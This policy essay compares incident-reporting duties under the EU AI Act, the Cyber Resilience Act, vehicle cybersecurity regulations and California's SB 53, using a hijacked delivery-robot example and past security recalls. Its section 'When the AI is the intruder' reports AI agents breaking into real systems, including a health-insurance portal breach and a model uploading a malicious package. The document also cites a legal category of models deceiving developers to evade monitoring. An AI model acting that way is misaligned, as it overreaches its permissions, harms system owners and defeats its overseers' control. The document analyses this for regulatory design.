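Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report if the system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. AI CERTs lists the same three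 deadlines.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summary by the privacy think tank FPF. In 2025 the European Commission also expected it to apply from August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of their providers' duties, but Article 73 is in another chapter and kept the Act's general start date, which the amendment left unchanged.

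Article 73 applies to almost nothing yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them have not taken effect. A provider of hiring software could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report before December 2027. The Commission's guidance might have settled the question, but FPF noted in July that the Commission had not published the final version.

Regulation 155, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires a carmaker to report the results of its monitoring at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant", and to confirm that its defences still work. The regulation does not define "relevant", so a carmaker and an authority could disagree about whether an attack can wait until the next annual report.

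Regulation 185, on automated driving, is due to take effect in January 2027 and will not require anyone to report until it does. The parallel global regulation includes a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of incident:

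- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

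### A stolen credential and a fleet of robots

Suppose a US company sells delivery robots in the EU through a Dutch importer and manages them through its own cloud service. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, robots in several cities turn round and drive to the same car park, without hurting anyone. By 3 p.m. the company's engineers have established that somebody used a stolen cloud credential to command them.

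The Cyber Resilience Act applies because the attacker took over an important function of a connected product, and the product here includes the cloud service. The maker would probably report the takeover as a severe incident, since a stolen password is not necessarily a flaw in the product. If the cloud service had a flaw that let one login control other customers' robots, the maker would also have to report that flaw as an exploited vulnerability.

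The clock starts when the company "becomes aware" of the incident. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, says the term has the same meaning as in EU data protection guidance, where it means having a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has happened. That guidance also lets a company investigate briefly first. In the example, the clock probably starts at 3 p.m., when the engineers identify the cause. If they had ignored the robots' behaviour until Wednesday, the company would have a much weaker case for starting the clock late.

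The early warning is therefore due by 3 p.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 3 p.m. on Thursday. If the company sends the notification on Thursday 10 December, its final report is due by 10 January. For any flaw in the cloud service, the final report's deadline would depend on when the company releases a fix. If it released one on 20 December, that report would be due by 3 January.

The company also has to report to the right country. It has no office or authorised representative in the EU, and its main importer is in the Netherlands, so it reports to the Dutch team. ENISA warns that a team may invalidate a report sent to the wrong country, and the company would then have to resend it. Once the Dutch team has the report, it normally passes it to the teams in the other countries where the robots are on sale.

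None of the other four rules requires a report:

- Article 73 does not apply directly to the robot, which counts as machinery. The amendment by the European Parliament and Council requires equivalent reporting duties for machinery by August 2028, but even then this attack might not qualify, because it caused no serious harm.
- Regulation 155 does not cover pavement robots.
- Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and it too is for road vehicles.
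- SB 53 does not apply because the attacker stole a credential for the robots and not a model's weights, and nobody was injured.

If the attacker also watched through the robots' cameras, EU data protection law may require a separate report to a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Orrick notes that the reporting duties also overlap with those in NIS 2, an EU law on the security of organisations in important sectors.

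The 24-hour duty might not apply if the company built the robots only for its own fleet, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products placed on the market. The public would face the same danger, but the authorities might not be told of an incident.

The duty also would not apply if the attacker had hijacked cars, because type-approved cars are exempt from the Act. Regulation 155 has no 24-hour deadline. The maker of a hacked robot vacuum therefore has to warn the authorities within 24 hours, while a carmaker may be able to wait for its annual report, unless another law requires it to act sooner. This difference is hard to justify, since a hijacked car can do far more damage than a vacuum.

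### When the AI is the intruder

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

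Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, the Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

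Unlike in the robot example, no outsider took over the AI system in these cases. It entered somebody else's computers itself, so rules written for compromised products fit them badly.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not have applied to the Australian portal, but a similar break-in could happen in Europe. Under the Act, the maker of the product that the agent broke into would then have to report it. The agent's developer would not have to, unless the incident also affected the security of the developer's own product. Yet the developer is likely to know first because it has the agent's logs, while the other maker might never notice the break-in.

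The Act would not cover many targets. Orrick explains that it generally excludes software that runs remotely and that users reach only as a service. That would usually exclude government websites and agents available only through a web page.

The reporting trigger for exploited flaws requires a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an agent that breaks into a system to finish its task is one. The definition of a severe incident is more useful because it depends on the effect, not on anyone's intentions. If an agent planted malicious code in a commercial robot's update system, the robot's maker would probably have to report it, whatever the agent's aim.

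The Act also allows anyone, including a developer, to report an incident or near miss voluntarily. If a flaw is being exploited or the incident is severe, the national team must tell the affected maker without undue delay. Voluntary reporting would suit a developer that discovered a break-in by its own agent, but ENISA's platform does not yet accept such reports.

The AI Act has a separate duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days. The incident must also meet the Act's definition of serious. Reading European patients' records without permission might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but a break-in at an Australian portal with minor effects probably would not.

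SB 53 covers both companies, which are frontier developers based in California. But on the published facts, neither the Medicare breach nor Anthropic's four incidents caused the deaths, injuries or huge losses that would make reporting mandatory. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, so its incidents would not count as deception either. Companies can therefore mostly choose when and how to disclose such cases.

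A better rule would require the developer to tell both the owner of the system and the incident response team in the owner's country. The reporting period could start once the developer was reasonably certain that its agent had entered without permission. If OpenAI had known in June, a 72-hour limit would have given the Australian government about three months' more notice. The rule would need a threshold, because agents visit huge numbers of websites and may often try a page they should not. It could be limited to cases where an agent read private data, changed something or left code behind.

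Developers might hesitate to report what could amount to a crime. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by providing that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, but it gives no immunity for the incident.

### From a report to a recall

After the attack in the robot example, the first remedy would be to cancel the stolen credential, which takes minutes and needs no new software on the robots. The maker would then have to find out how the thief got the credential and why it could move so many robots. If a design fault was the cause, that fault would need a patch.

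Until December 2027, incident reports under the Cyber Resilience Act serve mainly to warn other countries and users, because the Act's powers to order repairs and recalls start only then, with its main obligations. Until then, authorities would have to rely on other laws, such as those on machinery, to remove a dangerous robot from the streets.

Even after that date, a robot sold in 2026 stays subject to the reporting rules, but its maker does not have to bring it up to the Act's security requirements unless someone substantially modifies it. According to Orrick, even a substantial modification does not require bringing the entire older product into compliance. The Act might therefore require a maker to report an exploited flaw in such a robot but not to fix it.

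For newer products, the maker will have to correct a robot that no longer complies, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate. Withdrawal means taking unsold robots off the market, while a recall also covers those customers already have. National response teams pass relevant information to the market surveillance authorities, which can order these steps. The maker must also keep its risk assessment current. According to Orrick, makers have to check whether new threats require different tests, rather than just repeat the same ones at fixed intervals.

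Most delivery robots will have only the maker's own declaration, so an authority will have no outside certificate to withdraw, but it can still restrict sales. A notified body that has issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer complies and the maker has not fixed the problem.

Under Regulation 155, the approval authority must check the carmaker's report and require the carmaker to fix any defence that no longer works. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the management system. It may also withdraw a vehicle type's approval if the carmaker or sample vehicles fail to comply. If it withdraws a type approval, it must immediately notify the other countries.

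Withdrawing the certificate puts strong pressure on the maker, but cars already on the road still have the flaw until they are patched. It could even delay the patch, because an update that needs an extended approval might have to wait until the maker has a valid management certificate again. An authority would usually do better to demand a repair first and withdraw the certificate if the maker refuses or can't be trusted to carry it out.

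Products have been recalled and withdrawn on security grounds before, though the clearest examples come from outside AI. In 2019, Iceland used the EU's alert system for dangerous products to announce a recall of the Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch from the German company Enox. The watch's server gave access to data without a login, and an attacker could locate a child or make the watch call any number they chose. Enox objected that a German regulator had passed the watch the year before.

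DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and it had passed regular audits. In July 2011 it discovered that an intruder had created false certificates, but it did not tell the public. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet users, mostly in Iran. After this became public, the Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of the most trusted kind of certificate, and the company went bankrupt the same month.

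The main case involving driverless cars arose from a crash, not an attack. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Authorities need such powers, but these powers also give makers a reason not to report incidents. If every honest report put its certificate at risk, a maker might avoid looking closely at its logs. Regulation 155 partly counters this by making inadequate reporting a ground for withdrawal. Authorities could strengthen the incentive to report by treating a prompt report and a good repair as evidence that the maker's management system works.

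### Telling people before a fix exists

Fast disclosure lets people protect themselves. The owner of a hijacked robot can disconnect it, and other makers can check whether they use the same component. A national team may notice that one attacker caused three apparently unrelated faults. In the DigiNotar case, an early warning would have let browser makers reject the false certificates weeks sooner.

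The main argument for delay is that publicly describing an unrepaired flaw also helps new attackers. Early reports are often wrong, and writing them may take engineers away from the repair. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to a thief.

The argument for delay is much weaker once an attack is under way, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules make this distinction. Even if they had been in force when tokay0 found the Shark vacuum flaw, SharkNinja would probably not have had to report it, because there was no public evidence that criminals had used it, though the company could have reported it voluntarily.

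Under the Act, makers must report exploited flaws to authorities quickly, but publication can wait. The 72-hour notification describes only the general nature of the attack, and the maker can mark the information as sensitive. The national team may delay passing it to other countries for as long as strictly necessary, under conditions the European Commission set out in a separate act. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when sharing the details would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA receives only a summary at first. ENISA adds the flaw to a public database once a fix or other remedy is available and the maker agrees.

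Informing users is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The maker has to tell affected users about the problem even if no fix exists, and a message to 100,000 robot owners will soon reach attackers. A sensible message would explain how to reduce the danger, for instance by disconnecting the robot, without describing how the attack works. If the maker takes too long, the national team may inform users itself. It can also inform the public, or require the maker to do so, if this is necessary to contain the incident or otherwise in the public interest.

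A period of secrecy is reasonable for flaws that nobody has exploited, but it needs a limit. SharkNinja repaired its cloud service only after tokay0 had published his method. Publication may not have caused the repair, but a maker that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has less reason to hurry.
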